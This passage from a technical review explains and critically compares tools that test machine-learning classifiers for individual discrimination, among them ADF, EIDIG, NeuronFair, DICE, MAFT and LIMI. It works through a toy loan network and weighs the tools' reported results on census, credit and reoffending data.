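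Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with up to 1,000 tests for each. On average, 30.3% of the new method's tests revealed discrimination, compared with 6.4% for Themis. Themis did better in one case, fraud detection by age, where it found three discriminatory inputs and the new method found none. Every model in the experiment was a logistic regression, which people can interpret directly. The method needs only a model's outputs, so it would run on a neural network, but these results don't show how well it would work there.

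The symbolic part of the method also contributed less than the method's name suggests. Of the 3,638 discriminatory inputs the method found, 3,575 came from directed search, which, like Aequitas, stays close to cases already found. Undirected search found four, though it had the lowest priority and ran only 150 tests. The paper still concludes that training data was a better source of first discoveries. In one comparison on census data, testing 500 real records found 20 cases of discrimination by sex, while testing 500 random ones found five.

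A surrogate can easily be wrong about the original model. For the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 in group 0, a tree might give the rule "approve if income is above 0.45 and debt is below 0.65". Each threshold is exactly where the example network changes its decision if only that attribute changes. But an applicant in group 0 with income 0.5 and debt 0.6 satisfies the rule, and the network refuses them with a score of −0.2. The rule fails here because the tree treats income and debt separately, whereas the network weighs one against the other. The explanations can also be unstable, since a new tree fitted for a similar applicant may give different conditions.

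Such errors do limited harm in Symbolic Generation, because the tool runs the real model on every input it generates. An inaccurate tree wastes tests but cannot create a false discriminatory pair. The risk is greater if someone treats the tree as an explanation of the model's decisions.

### Explaining pairs instead of single decisions

A list of discriminatory pairs doesn't show what the pairs have in common. Udeshi and colleagues acknowledge that Aequitas cannot locate the cause of the discrimination it finds. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool called Remi. It is designed to explain why a model treated two versions of a person differently, whereas most explanation methods are designed to explain why a model refused one person.

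Remi labels each pair "fair" if the two decisions agree and "unfair" if they don't, then trains a decision tree to predict the label. The branches that end in "unfair" become rules describing where the model discriminates. In a simple program that predicts reoffending, changing the sex reversed the decision for 206 of 6,908 people. Remi described all 206 with one rule: they were aged 20 or younger and had at most three prior offenses. The rule matched the program's code.

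Another test program discriminates through a proxy. It hires people based on college rank, where lower is better, and years of experience. An earlier step adds 5 to the rank of applicants from one ethnic group. The program hires anyone with a rank of 5 or lower, and anyone whose experience minus rank is above −5. Someone with rank 16 and 13 years of experience has a difference of −3 and is hired. If the same person belonged to the group whose rank is raised, their rank would be 21 and their difference −8, so they would be rejected. The hiring step doesn't use ethnicity, so changing ethnicity alone would not reveal the discrimination. Remi adjusts the rank as well, and found 2,250 discriminatory cases among 30,000 applicants.

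This answers the proxy objection, but only because the code specifies how ethnicity affects rank. For models trained on census data, Remi makes a few obvious adjustments, such as changing "husband" to "wife" when it changes a person's sex, but nobody has a formula for how race affects where people live. The paper acknowledges that other dependencies may be unknown and that some of the generated people may be invalid.

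The hiring program also shows how a good surrogate can obscure a simple cause. For an applicant in the favored group with a rank above 5, ethnicity matters exactly when their years of experience equal their rank or fall below it by less than five. Remi needed 97 rules to cover 98% of the cases, because its tree divides the applicants into boxes while the real boundary is diagonal. The rule that covered the most cases applies to ranks from 14.6 to 17.25 and experience from about 12 to 14.8 years. An applicant with rank 17.2 and 12 years of experience fits that rule, but the program would reject them whatever their ethnicity.

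A surrogate can imitate a program's decisions almost perfectly and still miss all of its discrimination. Akash and colleagues compared Remi with AFT, a fairness tester that fits a tree to a program's ordinary decisions. On three hiring programs, AFT's tree had an accuracy of 100%, to the precision reported, but located none of the discriminatory cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AFT, because the researchers stopped it after one round and it normally runs for many. But high accuracy is still weak evidence that a surrogate has captured a program's discrimination, because the discrimination may affect few inputs. Random testing of the neural network in the Aequitas study found that gender changed its decision for about 0.35% of inputs. A surrogate that ignored gender could still agree with that network on 99.8% of inputs, and it would wrongly suggest that gender plays no part.

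Akash and colleagues also applied Remi to 20 neural networks. On the 12 that predict income, its rules covered between 41% and 84% of the discriminatory cases that another search tool had found. Each network needed over 400 rules, with an average of 14 to 19 conditions per rule, so the full set is hard to read as an explanation. Some single rules were much more useful. For one network, a rule with two conditions covered 58% of the known cases. The true cause of the discrimination in these networks is unknown, so the rules can't be checked against it directly.

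The indirect evidence comes from using the rules as guardrails. When an applicant falls under an "unfair" rule, the system withholds its decision and refers the case to a person. On one income network, this reduced the discriminatory cases found by Themis from 7,173 to 4,111, but it also withheld 1,323 fair decisions. The largest reduction for any network is 70% according to the paper's abstract, but its detailed results show reductions as high as 95%, depending on which tool found the cases. Judging a guardrail also requires the number of fair decisions it withholds, because one that referred every case would achieve a 100% reduction.

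Retraining did worse in the same experiments. After the researchers retrained the 20 networks on cases found by Themis, the number of discriminatory cases rose in 15 of them. Aequitas had reported improvements for all six of its classifiers, but it checked the model after each addition to the training data and kept only the changes that helped.

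## Fairness tests that use gradients and neurons

With white-box access, a tester can use the network's gradient to move from an ordinary applicant toward a discriminatory pair, rather than relying on random sampling to find a first discriminatory input, as Aequitas does. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presented a tool for this, ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder).

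Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended ADF to text in a longer version of the work, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. They argue that discrimination is often more "hidden" in neural networks than in traditional decision software, because interpreting networks is still an open problem. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Testing it would require comparing networks that discriminate to a similar degree but differ in how easily people can interpret them. ADF would work the same way on the example network, where anyone can see the two weights on the group.

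### Following the gradient to a pair

ADF has two phases. The global phase looks for discriminatory pairs in many different parts of the input space:

1. Take a person from the dataset and check whether changing the protected attributes changes the decision. If it does, save the pair and go on to the next person.
2. If not, consider every version of this person with different protected attributes, and pick the one whose output differs most from the original.
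3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for both versions.
4. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected attribute, change that attribute by one step in the direction that raises the loss. Leave the other attributes alone, and move any impossible value back to the nearest allowed one.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the new person, up to ten times.

For somebody the network classifies correctly, raising the loss means moving toward the opposite decision. Take an applicant to the example network with income 0.9 and debt 0.2, whom it approves in both groups. In both, the score rises with income and falls with debt, so ADF lowers the income and raises the debt. With steps of 0.1, the search goes like this:

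| Step | Income | Debt | Score in group 0 | Score in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The third step produces a discriminatory pair, because the network approves this applicant in group 0 and refuses them in group 1. A single step of 0.4 would have missed this pair, because it would have led to an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6, where the network refuses the applicant in both groups.

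Methods for making adversarial examples can miss discriminatory pairs in the same way. They push one input across the decision boundary, and its counterpart in the other group may cross too. ADF uses the gradients of both versions to make this less likely. In tests on text, ADF found 22% more discriminatory examples than one standard attack and 18% more than another.

The local phase starts from the pairs already found and more often changes attributes that have little effect on the output, so that the two decisions are likely to stay different. For the pair at income 0.6 and debt 0.5, the score changes at rates of 2 with income and −1 with debt in group 0, and 3 and −2 in group 1. Without their signs, these rates add up to 5 for income and 3 for debt. ADF chooses attributes in inverse proportion to such totals, so if it used the score instead of the loss, it would change debt five times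 out of eight and income the other three. It then moves the chosen attribute up or down at random. Of the four possible moves of 0.1, only lowering the income fails to produce another discriminatory pair.

A step is less meaningful for attributes that aren't quantities. In Zhang and colleagues' census example, one step changes a person's working week from 40 hours to 41 and their native country from "missing" to country number 39. Countries are numbered arbitrarily, so the change of country isn't necessarily small. Text raises a similar problem. ADF replaces words with ones that have similar numerical representations, and in another example its ten "synonyms" for "Jews" include "Christians", "Nazis" and "Germans".

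### More cases, but not in proportion fairer networks

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas on networks with six layers. Each tool tried up to 1,000 starting points (600 for credit), then made 1,000 local attempts for every discriminatory input it had found. Four of the six comparisons were:

| Data and protected attribute | Discriminatory inputs, Aequitas | Discriminatory inputs, ADF | Seconds per 1,000, Aequitas | Seconds per 1,000, ADF |
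|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, age | 6,045 | 256,980 | 173 | 59 |
| Census income, gender | 2,930 | 47,644 | 158 | 79 |
| Bank marketing, age | 8,949 | 364,758 | 191 | 107 |
| German credit, age | 38,479 | 233,664 | 176 | 65 |

Across all six, ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas on average, but it was only about twice as fast at finding a given number of them. Much of the gap came from ADF running more tests. For gender in the census data, ADF's global phase found 334 starting pairs and Aequitas's found 37, which gave ADF nine times as many starting points for its local search. About 41% of ADF's distinct tests revealed discrimination, compared with 18% for Aequitas. When both tools started from the same inputs, ADF's local phase found 2.5 times as many cases.

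ADF also found 6.5 times as many cases as Symbolic Generation in 500 seconds, with nearly the same share of successful tests (42.8% against 41.5%). Symbolic Generation has to fit a decision tree and run a solver for each new input, whereas calculating a gradient takes little computation.

The purpose of collecting so many cases is to retrain the network on them. Zhang and colleagues added a random 5% of each tool's cases to the training data, then estimated how often the new network discriminated on random inputs. The rate fell by 57% on average with ADF's cases, 49% with those from Symbolic Generation and 45% with those from Aequitas. Finding 25 times as many cases brought a fairly modest gain in fairness. The results for tabular data don't include the networks' accuracy after retraining, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

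In *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, Zhang and Zhang presented EIDIG, a faster tool with the same two phases. It uses the gradient of the network's output instead of the gradient of the loss, which takes less calculation. For a yes/no decision, the two gradients lie along the same line, so the search loses no information about direction. In the global phase, each step keeps some of the direction of previous steps (*momentum*), which helps the search avoid getting stuck. In the local phase, EIDIG reuses earlier results so that it calculates gradients less often.

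EIDIG found 19% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and was a little over twice as fast. Retraining on those inputs reduced discrimination by 80%, and Zhang and Zhang describe the loss of accuracy as limited.

These tools use a network's internals but don't help anyone understand them. A computer obtains the gradient by multiplying weights along the paths from each input to the output, and it can do this with millions of weights that nobody can interpret. ADF's global phase keeps only the signs of the results. *MAFT* estimates gradients from a model's outputs alone, so obtaining them doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. When the search ends, the tester has many discriminatory pairs but no explanation of how the network produced the discrimination. Zhang and colleagues list finding its root cause as future work.

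### Searching through the neurons that change most

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, tried to provide part of that account. Their tool, also called NeuronFair, measures how much each neuron responds when only the protected attribute changes:

```
activation difference = average over all pairs of |activation for x − activation for x'|
```

Here x and x' are the two versions of a person. The tool rescales these differences to lie between 0 and 1, then plots the share of a layer's neurons whose difference exceeds each possible threshold. It selects the layer with the largest area under this curve, which is also the layer with the largest average difference. Within that layer, it looks for the threshold that equals the share of neurons above it, and labels those neurons "biased neurons". If the threshold is 0.33, for example, about a third of the layer's neurons are above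 it.

The label can cover most of a layer. In one network trained on census data, 24 of the 32 neurons in the selected layer received it. DeepFAIT's statistical test for fairness-related neurons was similarly unselective.

NeuronFair then changes each applicant in the direction that should increase the activation differences in the biased neurons. It calculates gradients from the selected layer instead of the final output. This shorter path makes the gradients less likely to shrink toward zero, which can happen over many layers and leaves the search without a direction. It also uses momentum and adds a changing random selection of other neurons so that it doesn't keep finding similar cases.

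For gender in the census data, Zheng and colleagues report these results:

| | Aequitas | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory inputs found | 1,995 | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
| Share of tests that revealed discrimination | 8.4% | 16.4% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| Seconds per 1,000 discriminatory inputs | 346 | 298 | 156 | 122 |
| Discriminatory share of random inputs after retraining (2.88% before) | 0.45% | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.19% |

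NeuronFair found twice as many cases as EIDIG with almost the same success rate, so it gained mainly by trying more distinct inputs. Its advantage was largest in the global phase, where 864 of 1,000 tests revealed discrimination, compared with 404 for EIDIG. In the local phase, the two were practically equal. The retraining results again suggest that the number of cases matters little. NeuronFair found 61 times as many as Aequitas, but retraining on either tool's cases removed most of the measured discrimination.

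The paper gives an average speedup of 535%, but that average includes Symbolic Generation, which is far slower than the others. NeuronFair took 79% as long as EIDIG. On Compas, the reoffending dataset, it found fewer cases than both ADF and EIDIG. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the encoding caused this, since it turned each record into 400 inputs, most of them zero.

An independent comparison was less favorable to NeuronFair. In *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) ran ADF and NeuronFair for 15 minutes each on 21 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. NeuronFair found more discriminatory inputs in 7, ADF found more in 12, and they tied in 2. Selecting biased neurons may therefore add little to an ordinary gradient search. The experiments in the original NeuronFair paper can't show whether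 this is so, because NeuronFair differs from ADF in several ways and none of the paper's research questions separates the effects of those differences.

Zheng and colleagues also applied NeuronFair to networks that detect faces. To change a face's gender or race, they altered its pixels slightly until a separate classifier gave it a different label. Such a small change may not make a man look like a woman to a person, so a face detector that then changes its answer may be responding to the altered pixels rather than to gender. Retraining on these images reduced the activation differences by 54% on average and lowered the detection rate by less than one percent. The search had targeted these same differences, so the reduction is weak evidence that the detectors became fairer to people.

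### What a biased neuron is

The paper's main evidence that biased neurons cause discrimination is a comparison between inputs that revealed discrimination and inputs that did not. In the census network, NeuronFair's discriminatory inputs activated all 24 biased neurons, compared with 18 for EIDIG's and 15 for ADF's, while inputs that revealed no discrimination activated none. However, NeuronFair searches for inputs that affect these neurons, so its high coverage is expected. Activation of these neurons and discrimination may also occur together for another reason, such as both being common near the decision boundary.

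Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They report that setting the most responsive neurons to zero reduced discrimination, but they don't give the altered networks' accuracy. The example network shows why accuracy matters. If all incomes and debts are equally likely, changing the group changes h1 by 0.26 on average and h2 by 0.19, so h1 is the more "biased" neuron. Setting h1 to zero removes every discriminatory pair, but the score becomes −h2 − 0.5, which is never above −0.5, so the network refuses everyone.

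The first neuron responds to the group, but it also measures ability to pay, so removing it eliminates the basis for approving anyone. Setting h2 to zero does less damage, but it only reduces the share of applicants whose decision changes with the group from 21.7% to 20%. Setting both weights on the group to zero is the better repair because it changes only how each neuron responds to the group.

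A neuron can also respond strongly to the group without affecting any decision. Suppose the example network had a third neuron, h3 = max(0, g), that the score didn't use. Its activation would differ by 1 for every pair, so it would top the list of biased neurons, although removing it would not change the score. An activation difference shows only that the group affects the neuron, so to find out whether the neuron affects the decision, a tester has to change its activation and check whether the output changes.

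### Measuring discrimination in bits and forcing neurons on or off

Monjezi and colleagues built such interventions into a tool called DICE. Like HyFair, it counts how many different scores a person can get as the protected attributes change. It groups scores within 0.025 of each other and measures discrimination as log2(k) *bits*, where k is the number of groups. A bit is a unit of information, and each extra bit means twice as many groups.

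Suppose there are 16 combinations of sex, race and age:

| How the 16 scores are grouped | Discrimination by number of groups | Discrimination by Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four groups of 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 2.3 bits | 1.875 bits |
| Sixteen groups of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The last column shows *Shannon entropy*, an alternative measure that DICE also reports. It accounts for group sizes, so the fourth and fifth groups in the third row, which contain one combination each, count for less. A yes/no test for discrimination could at most distinguish the first row from the others.

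With one protected attribute that has two values, discrimination is either 0 or 1 bit. In the example network, an applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.1 scores 1.2 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. This counts as 1 bit of discrimination even though the network approves the applicant either way, because the measure includes score differences that don't change the decision.

DICE can therefore rank cases by severity, as HyFair does. In an hour of testing a census network, DICE generated about 230,600 test cases, and on average only six of them reached the highest severity found. The finer measure may also help the search, since the search can use small improvements before any decision changes. With sex as the protected attribute in the census data, DICE found about 79,000 discriminatory inputs in 15 minutes, compared with 21,600 for NeuronFair and 18,200 for ADF.

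To locate the cause, DICE first picks the layer where sensitivity to the protected attributes grows most. It then fixes the activation of one neuron at a time, once on and once off, and compares the resulting discrimination. It uses only values that keep the network's accuracy within five percentage points of the original. In the example network, a condition like this should prevent DICE from recommending that h1 be off, provided enough applicants deserve a loan.

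Forcing one neuron on or off had these effects in six of the ten networks that Monjezi and colleagues tested:

| Network | Intervention | Accuracy before and after | Average number of score groups before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student grades | on | 100% → 98% | 6.4 → 2.3 |
| Reoffending | on | 97.6% → 97.1% | 5.2 → 2.7 |
| Bank marketing | on | 92.3% → 89.3% | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| German credit | on | 100% → 95.6% | 5.1 → 3.5 |
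| Census income | off | 88.2% → 85% | 22.7 → 18.2 |
| Heart disease | on | 96% → 91.6% | 6.9 → 6.6 |

The repair cut the reoffending network's number of score groups by almost half and its accuracy by half a percentage point. The heart disease network lost over four percentage points of accuracy for almost no benefit. Even after the repair, the census network gave the same person about 18 distinguishable scores, depending on sex, race and age. The paper doesn't report how many decisions still changed, which matters most to an applicant.

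These experiments show that the chosen neurons affect how strongly the scores depend on protected attributes. A correlation could not show this, because a neuron like h3 can respond to a protected attribute without affecting the score. The interventions don't show what the neurons represent or whether they also contribute to legitimate predictions, though the loss of accuracy suggests that some do. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not meant to explain a network.

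They also suggest that a cause at the input layer points to discrimination in the training data. That is doubtful, because the training data influence the weights in every layer. DICE selected the second layer in seven of the ten networks, although the networks performed quite different tasks. All ten had the same design, so the result may reflect that design, or the way DICE compares layers, more than where discrimination begins.

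Neither retraining a network nor holding a neuron at a fixed value guarantees that the repaired network treats everybody fairly. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims to guarantee individual fairness, which would combine repair with the kind of proof that verifiers produce.

### A fairness checker in the code editor

DICE was a command-line research tool. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) puts DICE's methods into an extension for the code editor VS Code. When a developer right-clicks on a dataset, the extension trains a small network on it, measures discrimination in bits, searches for discriminatory inputs and ranks the neurons by their effect. This takes about 12 seconds if the network is already trained. The tool is meant for use before the developer has built a model, so it tests the small network instead, and the developer's eventual model may behave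 differently.

On German credit data, the tool rated the substitute network as discriminatory for all 200 applicants tested, yet the mean *disparate impact ratio* was 0.94. This ratio is the lowest chance of a favorable outcome divided by the highest, and a value below 0.8 is a warning sign in US employment practice. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari conclude that individual and group fairness can disagree, which is true, but these figures are poor evidence of it.

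The paper's formula averages the network's predicted probability over all versions of an applicant, then calculates the entropy of that average. If a network gives every version of an applicant a 50% chance of being a good risk, it doesn't discriminate, but the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible. The tool counts anything above 0.1 bits as discriminatory, which covers every average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7%. The measure therefore can't distinguish discrimination from ordinary uncertainty. DICE's count of score groups would correctly give this applicant 0 bits.

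The German credit network's predictions were very uncertain. Their mean entropy was 0.935 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 35% or 65%. The network classified only 68.5% of applicants correctly. Since 70% of the applicants in this dataset are good risks, approving everyone would have been correct slightly more often.

By the paper's formula, the tool calculates a ratio for each applicant across different values of age and sex. The 0.94 ratio is the mean of these, so it doesn't compare groups either. It suggests that changing age or sex usually made little difference to an applicant's chances. The ratio fell below 0.8 for only 3.5% of applicants. The paper reports that the rates of favorable predictions did differ between groups, by 9.5 percentage points on average.

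The accuracy of 68.5% also casts doubt on some earlier results. FairLint-DL measured it on applicants kept out of training. ADF, NeuronFair and DICE all used German credit networks of similar size with a reported accuracy of 100%, which suggests that those networks had memorized the records they were tested on. If so, DICE's 4.4-point loss of accuracy on this dataset is weak evidence of how the repaired network would treat new applicants.

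### Tracing a decision to the training labels

All these tests can pass a network that learned from unfair decisions, as long as changing the protected attribute doesn't change its answer. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) start from such cases and ask whether a person would have received a different decision if a few labels in the training data had been different. For a loan network, a label might be a loan officer's past decision to refuse someone.

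With 10,000 training examples, there are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to choose ten labels to change, which is too many to try. The method therefore ranks the examples by their likely influence on the person's decision, changes the labels of the top-ranked ones, retrains the network and checks the new decision. If the decision changes, the altered data form a *counterfactual dataset*.

The ranking averages two scores. One comes from a linear surrogate model, for which a formula gives each training label's influence on a prediction. The other is *activation similarity*, the share of hidden neurons that are either on for both people or off for both. In larger networks, neurons near the output count for more. In the example network, the refused applicant in group 1, with income 0.6 and debt 0.4, activates both neurons. A poorer person in group 0, with income 0.3 and debt 0.5, also activates both,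 so their similarity is 1. The applicant's similarity to their counterpart in group 0, who has identical finances but activates only h1, is just 0.5.

On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues could change each eligible label in turn to find which decisions depended on a single label. In the German credit data, the decisions for 38 of the 182 people tested did. Their method found such a label for all 38, trying at most a tenth of the eligible labels for each person. With the same number of attempts, choosing labels at random found one for 17 people, and choosing the most similar training records found one for 15. On four larger datasets, where the method could change up to 0.1% of the labels, it reversed the decision for 9% to 22% of the people tested.

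In one case from the reoffending data, changing two labels was enough. One belonged to a person with a record identical to the tested person's, and the other to someone with two fewer prior offenses. Activation similarity helped find this evidence, but the tested person could understand it without knowing anything about neurons, and could also dispute the two labels.

Like DICE, this method makes a change and observes the effect, but it changes the training data rather than the neurons. A reversed decision shows that the original one depended on the chosen labels, but not that those labels were biased, because many harmless alterations might also reverse a decision near the boundary. Choosing labels at random also reversed decisions fairly often, which suggests that some of these decisions were fragile. Kim and colleagues leave it to experts in the social sciences to decide which labels to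 suspect, since this can't be determined from a network's gradients or activations.

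## Comparing the two approaches: does access to the inside help?

ADF found far more discriminatory inputs than Aequitas, but the two tools differ in their search methods as well as their access to the network's internals. An experiment that measures the value of access has to keep the search the same and change only the access. *MAFT* comes close with a tool of the same name, which follows EIDIG's search but estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of calculating it from the weights.

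### Estimating a gradient from outputs

MAFT raises one attribute by a small amount h, runs the network again and divides the change in the output by h:

```
estimated gradient for attribute i = (output with attribute i raised by h − original output) / h
```

In the example network, the applicant in group 0 with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 scores 0.3. With h = 0.1, raising the income to 0.7 gives a score of 0.5, so the estimate for income is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.1 = 2. Raising the debt to 0.5 gives a score of 0.2 and an estimate of −1. Both estimates are exact because neither neuron switches on or off during the step. With h = 0.4, the debt rises to 0.8, the second neuron switches on, and the estimate for debt becomes −1.5.

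A smaller step h usually gives a more accurate estimate, but if h is too small, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic obscure the difference between the two outputs. In MAFT's experiments, steps of 0.000001 or less worked badly, and results were stable from just above 0.00001 up to 10. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since the global phase of the search uses only its sign.

For a person with n attributes, estimating the gradient takes n + 1 queries to the network. MAFT runs all the altered versions through the network in a single batch, which on the tester's own computer is almost as fast as calculating the real gradient. But batching doesn't reduce the number of queries. One of the datasets, on medical spending, has 137 attributes, so each gradient takes 138 queries. Each step of the global search needs gradients for two versions of a person, or 276 queries, which could be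 expensive for an outside auditor who pays for each one.

The researchers compared the tools on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with three runs of each:

| MAFT compared with | Discriminatory inputs found | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| ADF (white-box) | 7.9% more | 70.8% faster |
| EIDIG (white-box) | 5.6% more | 15.9% slower |
| Aequitas (black-box) | 1,369% more | 28.4% slower |

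There was no statistically significant difference between ADF, EIDIG and MAFT in the number of discriminatory inputs they found, or between EIDIG and MAFT in speed. This doesn't prove that the tools are equal, particularly when results vary a lot between datasets, but the averages were also close. EIDIG's first author helped refine the experiments, so a badly configured EIDIG is unlikely to explain the result. The estimated and real gradients also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 on most benchmarks.

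So for this kind of search, a tester with enough queries loses little by not having the weights. EIDIG uses the weights without any understanding of how the network works, so this comparison doesn't show whether such understanding would help. Someone who could read a network might not need to search at all, as in the example network, where they could look at the two weights on the group.

MAFT needs the network's output as a probability, but many lenders would tell an auditor only whether they approved the loan. For such cases, *MAFT* suggests counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, though it calls this substitution coarse. In the example above, the applicant stays approved after either change of 0.1, so both estimates are zero and the search has no direction to follow. Access to a score may therefore matter more to the tester than access to the weights.

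### What other researchers found when they re-ran the tools

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* provides a more independent comparison, since its researchers had not built any of the six tools they re-ran. Each tool generated 10,000 different test inputs for each model. For gender in the census data, these are the shares that revealed discrimination:

| Model | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | Symbolic Generation | ExpGA | BREAM |
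|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 29.1% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| Five-layer network | 27.2% | 30.8% | 32.5% | 22.6% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Logistic regression | 17.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Random forest | 15.5% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 17.3% |

The three tools on the left are white-box and the others are black-box. On the six-layer network, the best white-box tool found 30% more cases than the best black-box one. On the simpler models, for which the researchers had to adapt the white-box tools, the gap almost disappeared. People can read the weights of a logistic regression directly, but access to them made little difference because the tools used the weights only to guide a search.

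The re-run didn't include MAFT. The black-box tools it did include search quite differently from ADF and EIDIG, so their lower success on networks may come from the search method rather than the lack of access.

The re-run also casts doubt on an earlier ranking. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) introduced ExpGA, which uses an explanation method to choose starting points and then repeatedly combines and alters them. The paper reported that about 49% of ExpGA's tests revealed discrimination and that it did better than ADF. In the re-run, only 27% of its tests for this task did so, and it was behind ADF on both networks.

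Access helps much more when a tool can exploit the model's structure. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) studied models that add up the outputs of 50 small decision trees. Such a model divides the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes and gives everyone in a box the same score. Their tool, BoxQTE, reads the boxes from the trees and uses a solver to find the pairs of boxes that contain discrimination. It took 50 seconds on average to map all the discrimination in a model and draw up to a million cases from it. AFT, the most productive of four black-box tools, found about a twelfth as many cases in an hour. A ReLU network has no such boxes, and even for trees the work grows steeply with the size of the model.

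### Whether the cases are realistic

Altered records can describe people who could not exist, such as the female "husband" from earlier, and *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that changing sensitive attributes can lead to false positives. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this with a black-box tool called LIMI.

LIMI uses a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns lists of random numbers into artificial records, and the other tries to tell these from real ones. The list of random numbers is called a *latent vector*, and the space of all such lists is the *latent space*. LIMI searches this space instead of altering people's attributes directly:

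1. Generate a million artificial people and have the model under test decide on each.
2. Using the decisions the model was confident about, fit a flat boundary in the latent space between approvals and refusals.
3. Move each latent vector straight to this boundary, and also take one point a short distance to either side.
4. Turn these vectors into people, change the protected attribute and check whether the decision changes.

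The boundary is a linear surrogate for the model. If w is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it and b is a constant, step 3 calculates

```
z0 = z − (w·z + b)·w        (on the boundary)
z+ = z0 + 0.3·w             (slightly to one side)
z− = z0 − 0.3·w             (slightly to the other)
```

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.5, the vector (1, 1) moves to (0.46, 0.28). This single calculation replaces the step-by-step search of ADF and EIDIG. The two extra points make up for errors in the surrogate, whose boundary is flat although the model's usually isn't.

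To measure *naturalness*, Xiao and colleagues compared the generated people with the real dataset. The score averages how closely the distribution of each attribute matches and how closely the relationships between pairs of attributes match. These are the averages over seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, all for neural networks:

| Tool | Access | Naturalness | Discriminatory inputs found in up to an hour |
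|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Generation | outputs | 48.6% | 8,121 |
| ExpGA | outputs | 55.3% | 49,981 |
| Aequitas | outputs | 58.3% | 2,451 |
| EIDIG | gradients | 69.0% | 8,222 |
| ADF | gradients | 69.1% | 7,987 |
| NeuronFair | gradients and activations | 69.4% | 8,301 |
| LIMI | outputs | 81.3% | 149,711 |

Under a time limit, two black-box tools found more cases than any white-box tool, but the result was the opposite when every tool ran the same number of tests. Time limits favor tools that run many quick tests, and the results also depend on the computer and the code. For gender in the census data, ADF took about 312 seconds per 1,000 cases in this comparison, but 79 seconds in its creators' experiments. A fixed number of tests is a better basis for judging how much access to a model's internals helps.

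Retraining gives a more useful comparison, because Xiao and colleagues added the same number of cases from each tool. Before retraining, the bank-marketing network discriminated by age on 25.8% of random inputs. Retraining lowered this to 24.2% with NeuronFair's cases, 24.4% with ExpGA's and 13.2% with LIMI's, though accuracy fell by about one percentage point with LIMI's. Across all the networks, LIMI's cases reduced the rate by an average of 46%. Since each tool supplied the same number of cases, LIMI's advantage must come from which cases it found. Their greater realism is a plausible reason, but they may also have been more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

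The naturalness score describes a whole set of people and considers at most two attributes at once, so a set with a high score can still include an impossible person. LIMI can create one, such as a female "husband", because it changes the protected attribute after the generator has produced the record.

A tester may not need to create artificial people. In the same bank-marketing experiment, 27.9% of the real records were discriminatory before retraining, so changing only the customers' ages in the dataset's 45,211 records would reveal over 12,000 cases.

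*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* also uses real records, along with knowledge of how the attributes are related. Its method, CausalFT, estimates from the training data which other attribute the protected one affects most, such as marital status for age. During the search, the two versions of a person may differ in both attributes. CausalFT then looks for a real record that differs from a generated person only in the protected attribute, and discards the generated person if there is none. Adding CausalFT to the six tools improved their results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons. The gain came from knowing more about the data and required no new knowledge of the network.

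It is hard to see how the matching step could work with so many possible inputs. The eight datasets allow between 9.2 million and about 4 × 10^15 of them, and the largest dataset has about 85,000 test records, so a freely altered person would almost never match one. The paper says that failed matches are unlikely because the tools generate so many people, but 10,000 people is very few compared with 4 × 10^15 possible inputs.

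### Training conditions that change the ranking

Most of these comparisons use carefully trained networks, which a company short of time may not have. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) tested Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG under other conditions. They varied the *hyperparameters*, which are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers. They also varied the bias in which people the training data included (selection bias) and in which outcomes it recorded for them (label bias). Of 53 earlier papers they reviewed, 41 had kept all three constant.

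Du and Chen compared each condition with an ideal baseline in 36 combinations of dataset and tool, using 12 datasets. Poorly tuned hyperparameters improved the search for discrimination in only 15 of the 36, whereas selection bias improved it in 22 and label bias in 23. Biased data may have improved the search because the networks trained on it discriminated more, which a good test should detect.

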